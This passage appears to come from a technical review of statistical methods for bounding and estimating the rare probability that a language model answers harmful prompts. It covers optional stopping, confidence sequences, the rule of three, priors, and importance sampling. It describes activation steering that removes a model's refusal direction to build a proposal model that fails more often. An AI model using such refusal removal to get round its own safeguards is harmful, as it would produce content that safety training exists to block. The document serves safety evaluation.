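The formulas are also valid only if the tester chose n before seeing the results. Suppose a developer wants to show that p is below 0.01, checks the Clopper-Pearson interval after every response, and stops as soon as the upper limit falls below that value. If p is exactly 0.01, a single check at a fixed sample size would wrongly support the claim at most 2.5% of the time. But this developer can stop at 368 responses if none are harmful, at about 555 if one is, at about 720 if two are, and so on. The chance of a wrong claim reaches about 6% by 1,100 responses and approaches certainty if the developer keeps testing indefinitely. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing the sample size by peeking at the data as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

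Stopping can also bias the estimate upward. If the true probability p is 0.01, a tester who stops at the first harmful response and reports one divided by the number of attempts will report 0.047 on average.

Pilditch takes a Bayesian approach, in which the distribution of p after the test depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. Pilditch's software, optstop, stops sampling when the Bayesian interval becomes narrow enough. In nine test settings, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. However, the Bayesian argument doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will contain the true value for a particular p. Even apart from early stopping, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time in one of Pilditch's simulations.

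The stopping rule also suits rare harm poorly, because it ends sampling once the interval is within a fixed width, which was 0.05 in the tests. Pilditch recognises that an interval near zero can look more precise than it is, so when the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the rule. Sampling can still stop with an interval one percentage point wide, which is 100 times a harm probability of one in 10,000.

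A confidence sequence deals with the problem directly. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing p at each sample size considered separately. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each response, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains p:

P(L_n ≤ p ≤ U_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each response, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this is equivalent to 95% interval coverage under any stopping rule, so the tester may stop early, continue past the planned end, or decide after each response whether to continue. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes confidence sequences for benchmark accuracy, where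 evaluators often want to stop once the estimate is precise enough.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work, gives a simple way to construct intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6/(π²n²). These shares add up to one, so the chance that any of the intervals misses the true probability is at most 5%. The margin after n samples is √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)), where δ_n is 0.05 times the share for n. At 10,000 samples the margin is 0.034, so 10 harmful responses give an interval from 0 to 0.035. This upper limit is 19 times the Clopper-Pearson limit.

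Most of that extra width comes from the margin formula, which allows for the largest possible variance, that of p = 0.5. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a tighter formula of the same type to decide whether a model's error probability on one prompt is low enough for it to answer. At 10,000 samples the margin is still 0.018, far too wide for rare harm. (The printed formula also shrinks slightly too fast to hold at every sample size when p is one half.)

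The method of mixtures, an older technique that Howard and colleagues build on, works better for rare events. With a uniform prior, it keeps every p for which the probability of getting exactly the observed number of harmful responses among n is more than 0.05/(n + 1). The proof treats the test as a series of bets at fair odds against a particular value of p. If that value is correct, a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method discards a value when the bets against it have multiplied the stake by at least 20.

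For 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the resulting interval is 0.00016 to 0.0032, a little over twice as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Howard and colleagues report similar widening for their own intervals, which stay within twice the ordinary width over a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes. Width shrinks with the square root of n, so a tester who needs the same precision as an ordinary interval may have to draw up to about four times as many samples. When the question is only whether p exceeds some limit, stopping early can save more samples than the wider interval adds. In the toy model, a typical run has about nine harmful responses after 200 samples, which is enough to rule out any p of 0.01 or less.

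## What can be concluded when no harmful response is seen

A tester often sees no harmful responses from a well-trained model. In the 10,000-sample experiment by Angell and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B gave no harmful response to 257 of the 313 prompts. The harm probability p for each of these prompts may still be above zero, even though the observed share of harmful responses is zero. A clean test, meaning one with no harmful response, rules out only the larger values of p.

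### The rule of three

If the harm probability is p, each response is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 100 that is about 37%, so 100 harmless responses fit p = 0.01 quite well. For p = 0.05 it is 0.6%, so they fit p = 0.05 badly. The usual convention draws the line at 5%. The upper bound U is the value of p at which a clean test has exactly that probability:

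(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n · ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

U ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 samples the exact bound is 0.0295 and the rule gives 0.03. For five samples the exact bound is 0.45 and the rule gives 0.6, so small tests need the exact formula. Drug companies use the rule to state how common a side effect could be when no trial participant had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the result can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, which is expected of an upper bound.

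The exact formula is the upper limit of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that no other popular non-Bayesian method gives 3/n. The one-sided Wilson limit, for example, is about 2.7/n.

A two-sided 95% interval gives a higher bound, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 gives about 3.7/n, the version Nazeri and colleagues use for a single prompt. The tester has to fix n and choose between the two versions before the test. Switching to 3/n only after a clean test makes the error rate too high, even though the lower limit is then zero and p can't be below it. If the tester does this and uses two-sided intervals after all other tests, the intervals will miss p about 6% of the time for some values of p.

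| Upper bound on p | Clean samples, one-sided 95% | Clean samples, two-sided 95% | Clean samples, one-sided 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 36,887 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 3.7 million | 4.6 million |

Putting an upper bound on p takes far fewer samples than measuring it. About 30,000 samples with no harmful response show that p is below one in 10,000, while measuring a p of that size with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million samples.

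The figures in the table are enough only if every response is harmless, which is unlikely unless p is well below the bound. The chance that every response is harmless is 22% if p is half the bound and 74% if p is a tenth of it. For a 95% chance, p has to be about 1/58 of the bound. A single harmful response raises the one-sided bound from 3.0/n to 4.7/n.

### How often a prompt passes by luck

Seeing no harmful response in 100 samples is not enough to conclude that a prompt's harm probability is below 0.1%. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.1% would still produce 100 harmless responses about 90% of the time.

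| Harm probability | Chance that 100 samples are clean | Chance that 1,000 are clean | Chance that 10,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | below 0.01% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a clean test, one with no harmful responses, by comparing two candidate values of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test under the higher value divided by its probability under the lower one. For 520 samples and candidates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07. If the two values were thought equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. For candidates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. The same clean test therefore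 gives strong evidence about common harm but very little about rare harm. Kaur recommends that developers report the upper bound on p, which is one in 174 for 520 clean samples, instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from AIR-BENCH to Qwen2.5 7B five times each, and 4,923 of the prompts drew no unsafe response. In a separate run with 150 samples per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) drew at least one. For Gemma 3N E4B, the figure was 214 out of 5,610 (3.8%). Qwen's average rate of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the five-sample run found only about half of the prompts that drew an unsafe response in the 150-sample run.

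Errors by the judge probably account for some of the 790. The judge agreed with a human reader on 80% of 200 checked responses, and one false alarm in 150 samples is enough to make a prompt count as failing. But a prompt that sometimes draws an unsafe response can still draw none in 150 samples. Of the 84 Gemma prompts that drew an unsafe response in the five-sample run, eight drew none in the longer run.

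In a clean test the judge has flagged nothing, so false alarms can't have affected the result, but missed harmful responses could have. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses, the bound on the true probability of harm is 3/(s·n). A judge that catches half of them doubles the bound to 6/n, and one that never recognises a certain kind of harm gives no bound on that kind. Medical reviewers face the same problem with reports that a drug had no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

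The bound also applies only to the decoding settings used in the test. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a prompt that drew none at temperature 0.7 drew four harmful responses at temperature 1.0.

### Bounds that hold for every prompt at once

The 5% chance of error applies to one prompt at a time. If all 313 StrongREJECT prompts had harm probabilities just above 3/n, about 16 of them would still produce n harmless responses, and the tester would report a wrong bound for each. The tester can claim 95% confidence in the bounds for all the clean prompts together only if the chance of even one wrong bound is at most 5%.

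The Bonferroni correction achieves this by dividing the 5% among the prompts. It works because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 313 prompts:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05/313, which gives U ≈ ln(313/0.05)/n ≈ 8.7/n

Getting the same bound requires a little under three times as many samples. For a fixed n, the bound rises slowly with the length of the list, from 5.3/n for 10 prompts to 12.2/n for 10,000. Because the samples for different prompts are independent, the bound can be calculated exactly instead of with the Bonferroni inequality, but the result is still 8.7/n.

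After 10,000 samples for each of Olmo's 257 clean prompts, the bound is 0.03% (about one in 3,300) for each prompt separately and 0.087% (about one in 1,100) for all of them jointly. Lowering the joint bound to one in 10,000 would take about 87,000 samples per prompt, or 27 million across all 313 prompts tested. The correction has to count all 313, not just the 257 clean ones, because any of them could have come out clean by luck. The same reasoning applies to a tester who tries 20 system prompts and reports only the one with a clean test. If p were 3/n under all 20, at least one test would come out clean about 64% of the time.

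A tester may only want to know how many of the separate bounds are wrong, and the joint bound is stricter than necessary for that. On average, at least 95% of the prompts with p above 3/n should draw a harmful response. Only 56 of Olmo's prompts drew one, so at most about 59 are likely to have p above 3/n, which leaves at most about three wrong bounds among the 257 clean prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, 232 prompts drew a harmful response, and the same calculation allows about 12 wrong bounds among the 81 that did not. A clean result is therefore less reliable for a model that fails on most of the list, even though the bound for each prompt is the same.

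Pooling samples from many prompts, none of which drew a harmful response, would give a much smaller upper bound than the samples from one prompt. But this bound would apply only to the average probability of harm across the prompts, so a few prompts could still have a probability far above it.

### How a prior changes the bound

After n harmless responses, a Beta(a, b) prior on p becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior, and the 95% Bayesian upper bound is the 95th percentile of that posterior. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), the same as the ordinary bound after n + 1 harmless responses, or about 3/(n + 1). The bound is about 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), and about 0.6/n with Beta(0.1, 0.1).

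Statisticians offer priors of this kind to express a lack of information. After a clean test they give different bounds because each puts a different amount of probability close to zero, where the data can't correct it. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that none of these supposedly neutral priors makes the analysis objective, because their bounds differ so much.

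A prior also lets us predict the next responses. With the uniform prior, n harmless responses leave about a 50% chance that the next n will all be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same result in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* for software that has run without failing. The chance of exactly k harmful responses among the next n is about (1/2)^(k+1), so the chance of three or fewer is about 93.75% and the chance of four or fewer is about 97%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore warn against reading the rule of three as a limit of three events in the next n trials, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for that purpose.

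### Whether outside evidence of safety should count

Winkler and colleagues argue that an analyst should choose a prior that reflects everything known about the risk. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes X-ray images clearer, and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

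They first argue that nobody believes the alternative priors. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both assign a 50% probability to the agent harming more than half of all patients.

They also argue that a cautious bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter had the first positive result in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three suggests a false-positive rate of 3/13,000, which gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their own estimate of one in 14,000 gives 5.3%, so the cautious figure made the illness look less likely. A safety tester would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on the judge's false-alarm rate to dismiss the first response it flagged.

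The contrast-agent example also shows how a prior can contain more than its author intended. The two stated beliefs concern only the average and the 95% point, but the Beta distribution that fits them also assigns a probability of about two thirds to a risk below one in a million. Nothing in the example supports that probability, and the low bound depends heavily on it.

Littlewood and Strigini argue against relying on such priors when the required reliability is very high. They consider a program that has been tested for 1,000 hours without failing, and ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without failing. With one suitable prior, the observer must already give the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, which the test raises to 50%. Other priors in the same family start lower, but even with one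 that starts at 25%, the test only doubles the probability.

Both sides agree that ten thousand harmless responses have a probability of 99% if p is one in a million and 99.999% if p is one in a billion, so the responses can't show which value is closer to the truth. Any confidence about that has to come from the prior. They disagree about whether anyone has good enough evidence to justify a prior.

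The contrast agent could be compared with a similar product whose risk had been measured. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software developers can rarely make such a comparison, because they have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are and few records of how well their methods have worked. Even a perfect record doesn't help much if it is short. If someone starts with no information and sees a method succeed n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90%, far from the near-certainty that an extremely low failure rate requires.

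A language model's training is the same kind of evidence, and the tests in the earlier sections found many rare failures in models trained to refuse. Results for other prompts on the same model are better evidence. Broadwater and Broadwater used the five-sample results to train a program that predicts, from a prompt's wording and meaning, how likely it is to fail. They then ranked Qwen's 4,923 clean prompts, scoring each one without using results from closely related prompts. In the top tenth of the ranking, 41% failed in the longer run, compared with 16% of all the clean prompts. Outside evidence of this kind can raise the estimated probability that a clean prompt will fail, as well as lower it.

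For a published safety claim, the bound without an informative prior is the better choice, provided the developer also states n. Readers can then combine the result with their own prior, whereas they can't easily remove a favourable prior built into the bound.

A decision about deployment, however, requires a prior, and Kaur shows how it affects the number of samples needed. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. Release is then justified only if the clean result is at most 0.01 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. If "unsafe" means p = 0.1% and "safe" means p = 0.05%, this takes about 9,200 clean samples. If the prior odds were ten to one in favour of safety, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would be enough, which takes about 4,600.

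### What happened in software reliability

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

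They also warn against assuming what testing cannot show. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours. If the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, it could fail once in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would still most likely show no system failure. Engineers might then take that result as evidence of independence and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 1,000. A developer also assumes independence when multiplying a model's harm probability by the miss rate of a separate safety filter.

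Butler and Finelli slightly overstate what a test without failures shows. They write that one year without a joint failure gives confidence that the rate is below 1.14 in 10,000 hours, or one failure per year. But at that rate, 37% of years would pass without a joint failure. The rule of three gives a bound three times as high.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, and the aviation standard set no numerical requirement for software errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing.

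Language models are much easier to test than flight software. At 1,000 responses a second, the three million clean samples needed for a bound of one in a million take 50 minutes, and a bound of one in a billion takes about five weeks. Faster computers have made longer tests possible for conventional software too. Littlewood and Strigini write in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) that the main doubt then shifts to other things, such as whether the program that checks the test results is trustworthy. For a language model, that program is the judge. To have a 95% chance of raising no false alarm in three million harmless responses, a judge can wrongly flag no more than about one in 58 million.

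They also argue that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular low failure rate. A prior can express this by giving some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and each test without a failure then raises that probability. For a language model, this makes sense only under settings that can make p exactly zero, such as a cut-off on unlikely tokens.

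## Importance sampling with a model that fails more often

Plain sampling yields almost entirely refusals. When the harm probability p is one in 10,000, a 10% relative standard error requires a million responses, of which only about 100 are harmful. The model whose harm probability the tester wants to know is called the target model. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model, called the proposal model, that produces harmful responses far more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

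Statisticians have used this method for decades to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Wu and Hilton applied it to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where only the prompt was random. Angell and colleagues apply it to random responses to a fixed prompt.

### How the correction works

The toy model from the first section has three harmful responses, with a total probability of 0.047. Suppose a tester changes it so that it opens with "Sorry" 30% of the time instead of 90%, with "Well" 30% instead of 8%, and with "Sure" 40% instead of 2%. The second token's probabilities stay the same.

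| Harmful response | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, but" | 0.009 | 0.003 | 3 |
| "Well, first" | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.267 |
| "Sure, first" | 0.018 | 0.360 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.047 | 0.438 | |

The importance weight is a response's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. "Sure, first" is 20 times as likely under the proposal, so each one counts as a twentieth of a harmful response. "Sorry, but" is a third as likely, so each one counts as three. Among 1,000 responses from the proposal, the tester can expect 3 of "Sorry, but", 75 of the third kind and 360 of "Sure, first". Harmful responses make up 44% of the sample, but their weighted count is 9 + 20 + 18 = 47, which gives the correct rate for the target, 47 in 1,000.

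For the general case, let J(y) be 1 if the judge labels response y harmful and 0 if not. Write P for probabilities under the target and Q for probabilities under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for p by Q(y | x) gives

p = Σ P(y | x) · J(y) = Σ Q(y | x) · w(y) · J(y), where w(y) = P(y | x)/Q(y | x)

The second sum is the average of w(y) · J(y) over responses from the proposal. The tester therefore draws n responses from the proposal and computes

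p̂ = (w(y₁) · J(y₁) + … + w(y_n) · J(y_n))/n

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments is exactly p for any number of samples. A poor proposal makes the estimate noisier but does not shift that average.

The one condition is that the proposal can produce every harmful response the target can. If the toy proposal never said "Sorry", the estimate would settle at 0.038 instead of 0.047, and more samples wouldn't correct it. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every response the target can, including harmless ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state the weaker condition in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It is sufficient because harmless responses add nothing to the sum, so a proposal that never refuses is acceptable.

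At temperature 1.0 with no top-p or top-k cut-off, both models give every token some probability, so the condition holds. A cut-off on the proposal can make it fail. A cut-off on the target changes p, and the tester has to calculate the weights from the probabilities that remain after the cut-off.

The weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

w(y) = [P(y₁ | x)/Q(y₁ | x)] · [P(y₂ | x, y₁)/Q(y₂ | x, y₁)] · …

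Small differences between the target's and the proposal's token probabilities multiply over the length of a response. If the target gives each token of a 128-token response a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight of the response is about 500.

The weights correct for the choice of model but not for the judge's errors.

### What makes a good proposal

The best possible proposal produces only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target:

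Q*(y | x) = P(y | x) · J(y)/p

In the toy model, Q* would give "Sorry, but" 19% of the time, "Well, first" 43% and "Sure, first" 38%. Every weight would then equal p, so a single response would be enough to calculate p exactly. But writing down Q* requires knowing p. A tester could draw from Q* without knowing p by sampling from the target and discarding every harmless response, but each response kept would require 1/p draws on average, which is no better than plain sampling.

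Real proposals fall short of Q* in two ways, and Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate accordingly. Let f be the proposal's own harm probability. Then

variance of p̂ = (p²/n) · [(1 − f)/f + χ²/f]

The first term in the brackets comes from the scarcity of harmful responses under the proposal, and it is zero when f is 1. The second comes from uneven weights. The chi-square divergence, χ², compares the mix of harmful responses under the two models. It equals the variance of the weights among the harmful responses drawn, divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero when those weights are equal. If all of the target's harmful responses are of a kind that makes up a tenth of the proposal's harmful responses, χ² is at least 9.

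Dividing the variance by p² and solving for n gives the number of samples for a relative standard error r:

n = (1 − f + χ²)/(f · r²)

The formula reduces to the one for plain sampling when f = p and χ² = 0. The table shows its results for p = 1 in 10,000 and a target relative standard error of 10%.

| Proposal's harm probability, f | Chi-square divergence, χ² | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (plain sampling) | 0 | about 1 million |
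| 10% | 0 | 900 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 9 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | about 1 million |

With equal weights, a proposal that fails half the time needs 100 samples where plain sampling needs a million. If the divergence between its failures and the target's is 9, it needs 1,900, still about 500 times fewer than plain sampling. At a divergence of about 5,000, it has no advantage over plain sampling. A proposal that almost always fails can therefore be worse than one that fails a tenth of the time, if it fails in different ways from the target.

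The toy proposal has this fault. It fails 44% of the time, over nine times as often as the target, yet it still needs about 1,400 samples, compared with about 2,000 for plain sampling. "Sorry, but" responses make up 19% of the target's harmful responses but less than 1% of the proposal's, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of these rare, heavily weighted responses the sample contains. Something similar could happen with a real model. The forged-passport response that Angell and colleagues print opens with a warning that forgery is illegal, and a proposal with its caution removed may rarely write such a warning.

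### Building the proposal model

Angell and colleagues create their proposal by making the target model less likely to refuse. Earlier research found a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusal. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often, and the tester can choose how much to remove. This technique, called activation steering, requires no further training. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the importance weights more uneven.

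Two adjustments bring the proposal back towards the target. The first is mixing, which averages the two models' probabilities at every token:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · steered probability + α · target probability

When α is one half, the toy proposal opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "Well" 19% and "Sure" 21%. Its rate of harmful responses falls from 44% to 24%, but the number of samples needed for a 10% error also falls, from about 1,400 to about 970, because the weight of "Sorry, but" drops from 3 to 1.5.

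Mixing limits the weights only one token at a time. With α = 0.1, each token can multiply the weight by at most 10, so the limit over 100 tokens is 10^100, which is too large to be useful. A tester could instead choose between the two models once per response, using the target a tenth of the time. Every response then has at least a tenth of its target probability under the proposal, so no weight can exceed 10. For small p, this method takes at most about 10 times as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same precision.

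The second adjustment is to switch models partway through the response. The steered model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. The toy proposal already does this, switching after one token. Switching suits prompts where the opening largely determines whether the response is harmful. In the toy example, the target model complies 90% of the time once the response has begun with "Sure". Switching helps less with responses that start as a refusal and turn harmful later.

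The tester then has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share α and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which searches a grid of settings for the proposal closest to Q*. For 10% of the prompts, about 31, they generate trial responses, using randomly chosen settings for each one. The judge labels the responses, and each gets an importance weight based on the mixture of settings that produced it. For every candidate combination of settings, they then calculate

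score = Σ w(y_i) · J(y_i) · log Q(y_i | x)

and keep the combination with the highest score. A candidate scores well when it gives high probability to the harmful responses that account for most of the target's harm. Comparing candidates takes no new sampling, because each one only has to compute the probabilities of the same trial responses. The winning combination then serves for every prompt in the benchmark.

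A proposal can score fairly well in this search and still have very uneven weights. The score penalises it for the logarithm of its shortfall on a kind of response, while the variance grows with the shortfall itself. In the toy example, "Sorry, but" is 28 times too rare among the proposal's harmful responses, but the logarithm of 28 is only 3.3. The search also misses any kind of harm that none of the steered models produced in the trial responses.

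Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the failure to build and tune the proposal, and that finding them can itself be a rare-event problem. The objection is weaker for refusals, because the steering direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts, which are easy to collect, and the tuning uses responses from steered models, which fail often. The objection matters more for a behaviour that nobody yet knows how to steer a model towards.

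### The reported savings

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 StrongREJECT prompts from their experiment with 10,000 samples per prompt. They drew 1,000 responses per prompt from the proposal and compared each estimate with the share of harmful responses in the 10,000 plain samples. The two were close for most prompts. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

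They also estimated two failures that can follow an innocent prompt, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). For each, they used 20 leading questions, such as a request to describe the mating habits of a non-existent tree octopus. The targets were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the steering direction now pushed the model towards the unwanted trait. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The coherence requirement is needed because heavy steering can produce nonsense that a judge might mistake for a failure.

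Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in these tests. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two failures on these questions. The variance formula predicts this pattern. If a failure happens half the time, plain sampling reaches a 10% relative error with 100 samples, and a proposal that also fails half the time can't improve on that.

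As a further check, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 prompts, and estimated the harm probability of each rewording from 500 samples. This took about 3.9 million responses per model, whereas drawing 10,000 plain samples for each rewording would have taken 77 million. For 100 of the prompts, they then drew 100 plain samples for each one's highest-estimate rewording. With Llama 3.1 8B, 61% of these rewordings drew at least one harmful response, compared with 11% of the original prompts. The figures were 31% and 5% for Phi-4, and 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5 7B.

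This is good evidence that the high estimates are informative, especially since the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. It provides very little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 100, because 100 plain samples would seldom confirm or contradict them.

### How strong the comparison is

The figures of 10 and 20 are ratios of the sample sizes in the experiment (10,000 to 1,000 and 10,000 to 500) and don't measure how much the variance fell. The true saving could be larger, because the 10,000 plain samples used as the reference are themselves unreliable for rare harm, and comparison with them can't reveal that an estimate is more accurate than they are. But a 20-fold saving at one in 10,000 would be modest compared with the 10,000-fold saving that the variance formula allows for a proposal that fails half the time with equal weights. If the proposal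 fails half the time, a 20-fold saving would imply a chi-square divergence of about 250.

The measure of error also affects how large the advantage looks. Angell and colleagues average the logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and its reference. Zero has no logarithm, so they raise every estimate below one in a million to that value. For a prompt with p = 1/10,000, 500 plain samples contain no harmful response 95% of the time, and the resulting estimate of zero counts as 100 times too low. With a minimum of one in a billion, it would count as 100,000 times too low, and plain sampling would look much worse.

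The comparison also leaves out every prompt that drew no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples. That excludes 257 of the 313 prompts for Olmo 3 7B and 81 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest remaining reference value is one in 10,000, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the experiment can't test the method on anything rarer.

Leaving these prompts out makes the remaining references too high on average. A prompt with p = 1/50,000 has an 18% chance of drawing a harmful response in 10,000 attempts. Only then does it enter the comparison, with a reference at least five times too high, so a correct importance sampling estimate looks too low. The excluded prompts could also have been used to detect overestimates, though not underestimates. For example, an estimate of one in 100 for a prompt with 10,000 harmless responses would almost certainly be too high, since those responses put a 95% upper bound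 of about 3 in 10,000 on p.

Some of the published estimates are far too small to check against the references. For one prompt asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues report harm probabilities of about 5 in 10^12 for Phi-4, 1.4 in 10 million for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. If the Phi-4 figure is right, plain sampling at 1,000 responses a second would take over six years on average to produce the first harmful response, and over 600 years to measure the probability with a 10% relative error.

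Qwen's true probability can't be zero at temperature 1.0 without cut-offs, so the estimate of zero probably means that the proposal happened to draw no harmful response. The Phi-4 estimate may be close to the truth, or the proposal may have missed the kinds of harmful response that Phi-4 is most likely to give. Missing them would make the estimate far too low with no visible sign, and this problem grows as the harm gets rarer. Until someone checks such estimates independently, they show only that the harmful responses the proposal found are very unlikely under the target.

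Angell and colleagues report that 500 importance samples give a positive estimate of harm probability for far more prompts than 1,000 plain samples do. But importance sampling gives a positive estimate whenever the proposal produces at least one harmful response, however small its weight. A sufficiently harmful proposal would therefore give almost any prompt a positive estimate, so the count reflects how often the proposal fails and is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

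Pernice and Aranguri report a less favourable result from an outside test in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post that the interpretability company Goodfire lists under May 2026. They used Qwen 3 4B as the target and a version with its refusal direction removed as the proposal. They took prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, that had drawn no compliant response in 100 samples, and tried to predict which would draw at least one compliant response in 100,000 samples. Importance sampling did worse than their own method, which measures compliance in a series of blends of the two models and extends the trend to the target. Their method matched the accuracy of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

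Their importance sampling didn't use mixing, switching or tuning of the steering strength, so the result doesn't refute the full procedure. It does suggest that these adjustments matter, since just removing a model's refusals and reweighting the responses wasn't the best use of the samples. The task also tested how well a method separates two groups of prompts, and a method can do that well but still get the probabilities wrong. Extrapolating a trend also isn't guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate.

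### Access and cost

The method requires the target model's weights, because steering changes the activations inside the model. It also requires the target's probability for each token of a response that another model wrote. Testers who can reach a model only through a company's interface therefore can't use the method as it stands, which rules out most outside evaluation of the leading commercial systems. Developers can use it on their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can use it on open-weight ones.

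Besides steering, a different system prompt or further training can produce a proposal by making a model fail more often. Pernice and Aranguri note that AI companies usually have versions of their models with less safety training. Such a version could serve as a proposal if it uses the same token vocabulary. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the opening of the model's response. This would help outside testers only where a company offers both.

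Liu and colleagues sample only from the target, without a proposal, and generate more continuations of promising partial responses. They choose these partial responses using the model's internal activations, so their method needs the weights too. They also point out that a proposal built for one definition of harm may fail under another. For example, if a tester lowers the StrongREJECT threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, milder responses also count as harmful, and a proposal tuned for flagrant ones may rarely produce them.

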